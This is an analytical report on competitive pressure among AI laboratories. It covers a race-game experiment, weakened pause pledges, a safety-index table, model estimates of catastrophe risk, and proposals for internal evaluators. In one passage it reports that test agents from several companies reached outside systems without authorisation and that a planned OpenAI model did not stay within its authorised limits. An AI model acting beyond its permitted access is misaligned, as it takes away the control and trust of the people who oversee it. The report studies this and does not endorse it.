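Askell and colleagues, writing at OpenAI in 2019, defined a responsible company as one that tests its systems, is willing to delay a release, and will abandon a project it can't make safe enough. They acknowledged that responsibility "comes in degrees" but treated it as all or nothing for convenience. They believed many AI companies would like to develop AI responsibly, but that each might still spend too little on safety for fear of losing the advantages of being first. An outsider who sees a company cut a test short therefore can't tell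 whether it never cared about safety or cared but felt forced to by competition.

### Do people take more risks when they fall behind?

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, describes an online game in which pairs of people ran competing companies. In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more in that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize.

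The winner, but not the loser, could then lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 90%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 30% chance of losing everything.

The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs. On average, participants chose Unsafe 58% of the time. The figure was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%.

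Even at the highest maximum, players had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, a player could win by choosing Unsafe just once in nine rounds, with only a 10% chance of losing the money. Under the game's rules, that earned about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for the tie that would result from always choosing Safe.

The data supported neither of the researchers' preregistered hypotheses. People took about as many risks with a 90% maximum as with a 60% one, and their willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices in the race. The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. In their simpler analyses, the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the other player had just chosen Unsafe.

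The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by 26% in one version of the full analysis and 21% in another. The first effect was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the second was not significant (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when ahead. The simpler analyses, which estimated one effect of position for all situations, did not find that trailing players took more risks.

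These patterns also don't show what caused what, because each player's choices depended on everything both had done before. An important difference from an AI race is that a setback in the game hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hurt competitors and everyone else.

The experiment is therefore better evidence that people take more risks when others do than that being behind makes them reckless. If laboratories behave similarly, one careless developer could make several careful ones less careful, even if none of them is behind.

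### What laboratories promised and what they did

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. Anthropic had committed to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that commitment for when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

The new policy commits Anthropic to pausing only when it would lose little ground to competitors. There is a reasonable argument for this change, since a careful company that stops alone may let a careless one finish first. But a company with a short lead is under the most pressure to skip safety work, and a policy like this does not commit it to pausing.

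The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of companies by a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Some of the companies had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

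Around the same time, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all three wanted several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms others could verify. None of them committed to stopping first.

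Two of these companies later slowed down on their own. During 2026, test agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached outside systems without authorisation. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and it paused more training in September after another incident. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

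Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, had said in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that companies were planning to release new systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe. OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is a counterexample. However, OpenAI's pauses came after its agents had caused trouble, so they are better evidence that it will react to a visible failure than that it will wait before anything has gone wrong.

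Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model is more informative on that point. The company postponed the start of training by about six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Amodei (2026) set out the company's plans and his proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, according to Amodei, no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

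Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei could extend the training delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January.

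Amodei says leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so Anthropic's February policy probably did not require the delay it accepted. A company can therefore be more cautious than it promised to be, as well as less. But the six-week delay is short compared with a lead of several months, and Anthropic decides when the delay ends.

It is also unclear how much the decision cost Anthropic. Amodei described the delays as costly, but *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares rose on the news, less than two weeks after they began trading. If investors reward a short delay, a company may choose one without being especially careful. A six-month delay while a competitor is overtaking the company would be much stronger evidence that it is careful.

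Some safety commitments don't test a company's willingness to wait. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of building a system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished in October, about three months early. This work is useful if the company's own assessment is right, but Anthropic could do it without slowing anything down.

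### What an independent rating measures

For the July index, the Future of Life Institute collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It used 37 indicators in six areas, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, protection for whistleblowers, and "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how much each indicator should count, and the institute averaged their grades.

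| Developer | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 | F |

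The scores, on which an A is worth 4.0 points, don't divide the companies neatly into careful and careless. The largest gap is between Google DeepMind and Meta, but dividing them there would count a company with a C as careful. Rankings can also change quickly, as when xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in about half a year.

The three highest-rated companies also build some of the strongest models, so the more careful developers were not trailing in 2026, although Legg had expected in 2008 that they would be. But some of their lead in the ratings may come from having the staff to write detailed safety documents and answer questionnaires. Only five of the nine companies answered the institute's survey, and four of those five took the top four places.

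The index also measures things other than willingness to accept delay. A company can raise its grade by marking AI-generated images or publishing the instructions it gives its chatbot, neither of which has to delay a new model. Mistral, which lets anyone download and modify many of its models, objected that the framework doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

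A more serious limit is that the Future of Life Institute relied mainly on public information and could not verify what companies said. For example, it could not assess how well companies protect model weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this. The grades also predate the incidents and pauses of the summer and autumn, and the institute had not released a newer edition by early December 2026.

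### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

Gan used the model of three racing laboratories to calculate what would happen if a careful laboratory slowed down without waiting for the others. He limited the share of computing power that one laboratory spends on capability research and let the other two respond. The last column below isn't in the paper but follows from its formulas.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe | Chance if all three used the lower share | Restrained laboratory's chance of the commercial prize |
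|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 33% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 1% |

If only one of three laboratories limits itself, it achieves 27–30% of the risk reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. The other two still cause most of the danger, and they slow down only partly. When one laboratory slows down slightly, the others also slow down if the prize is worth more than three times a laboratory's ordinary business, but speed up if it is worth less.

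A laboratory that cuts its research to 0.06% would need 69 months to finish, while the other two would need about 20. If it were also the most careful of the three, the cut would ensure that a less careful laboratory finished first.

Anthropic's six-week delay is a much smaller step. By the same formulas, a laboratory that delays alone for six weeks lowers its chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 31%, and the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to about 74%. These estimates leave out any benefit from moving staff to safety work and the possibility that other companies follow its example.

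### Must a careful team be at the frontier?

A laboratory that stops competing loses influence over how the strongest systems work. Amodei argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on who builds it, and that when many organisations can build powerful AI, how they build it matters a great deal. A developer chooses which safeguards to add, how carefully to train a model, and whether to hold it back when something looks wrong. If somebody will build these systems anyway, a careful team can do some good by helping to build them.

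A careful developer may influence the others. Anthropic published its first scaling policy in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks within a year. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match the pledge. But this influence may not last under pressure, since all three companies had weakened their commitments to pause by mid-2026.

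The main objection is that each new careful team is also a new competitor. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. That year, Sam Altman wrote in an email to Elon Musk, later a co-founder, that if people were going to develop advanced AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they wanted a company that put more weight on safety. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board, started xAI in 2023 and said that he too wanted to build a safer AI.

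Each time, the founders didn't trust an existing laboratory to build powerful AI safely. They may have been right about that laboratory but overestimated how careful they would be once they had investors, customers and competitors. Founders' good intentions don't reliably predict how their companies will later behave. For example, the index's reviewers gave xAI an F and found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

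In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. Such a promise would let a careful team join the race without making the final stage more competitive. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a competitor qualifies, and in late 2026 it was still racing against Anthropic and Google.

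Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the effect of extra competitors. The chance of a catastrophe is 53% when two laboratories race, 75% with three, and 81% with four or five. The increase from three to four is smaller because the laboratories are soon spending all the computing power they can on capability research. If the real race is similar, OpenAI's entry into a field with few serious competitors may have raised the risk more than a new company's entry would today.

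These figures assume that the newcomer races as hard as the others. If a third laboratory joined and did almost no capability research, the chance of a catastrophe would be the 57% in the earlier table, slightly higher than the 53% with only two laboratories. The four-point difference means little, because the comparison combines two of Gan's calculations and is sensitive to how the danger is split between laboratories. But the comparison does suggest that a newcomer's restraint alone cannot justify its entry. The justification has to come from things the model leaves out, such as safety methods that others adopt, or evidence that persuades governments to set common rules.

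A founder could reply that if a careful team stays out, a careless one may take its place, so the careful team would raise the average level of care without adding to the number of competitors. The argument is good when investors would have funded a similar company anyway. It is weaker when the founders attract money and researchers because of their reputation for safety, since some of those researchers might otherwise have stayed in universities or at safety organisations. Even if the newcomer is somewhat more careful than its competitors, helping it can backfire if they respond by cutting corners, as Jensen and colleagues found.

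### What evaluators inside the companies could reveal

Outsiders currently judge how careful a developer is from published documents and the occasional leak. Mathur reports that Amodei wants the law to require independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators could see much of what the index's reviewers could not.

The reviewers found it unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without top executives' approval. OpenAI's leaders can overrule their safety advisory group. An evaluator inside either company could learn how often executives had rejected warnings and what they were worried about at the time. If a competitor announced a launch date and the company then cut a three-month test to three weeks, the evaluator would see both the original plan and the change. Over several launches, these observations would show whether the company's caution depends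 on its position in the race.

Evaluators could also measure how a company divides its computing power between customers, safety research and capability research. But a company that devotes a larger share to safety may not be safer by the same proportion. In Gan's model, if all three laboratories raise the share for safety from 5% to 25%, they also raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of a catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. If a common rule also limited capability research, the chance would be about 4%.

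An evaluator with access may still not be independent. If it depends on a company for income or future access, it may hesitate to criticise that company, and the company may control what it can publish. For this reason, the institute now asks companies in its survey about financial ties to their evaluators. Under Amodei's proposal, regulators could block a release or stop training if the risk was unacceptable, so a bad report would have consequences even if the public never read it. The September pledges were voluntary and gave nobody that power.

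An evaluator can't observe what a company would do in a situation it has never faced. A company with a comfortable lead may follow its safety plan, and its staff may sincerely expect to do the same if they fall behind. Evaluators could ask the company to decide in advance how long it would delay a release after a failed safety test, even if a competitor was about to launch, and then report whether it kept its word. But evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic can't find out what DeepSeek or Mistral would do.
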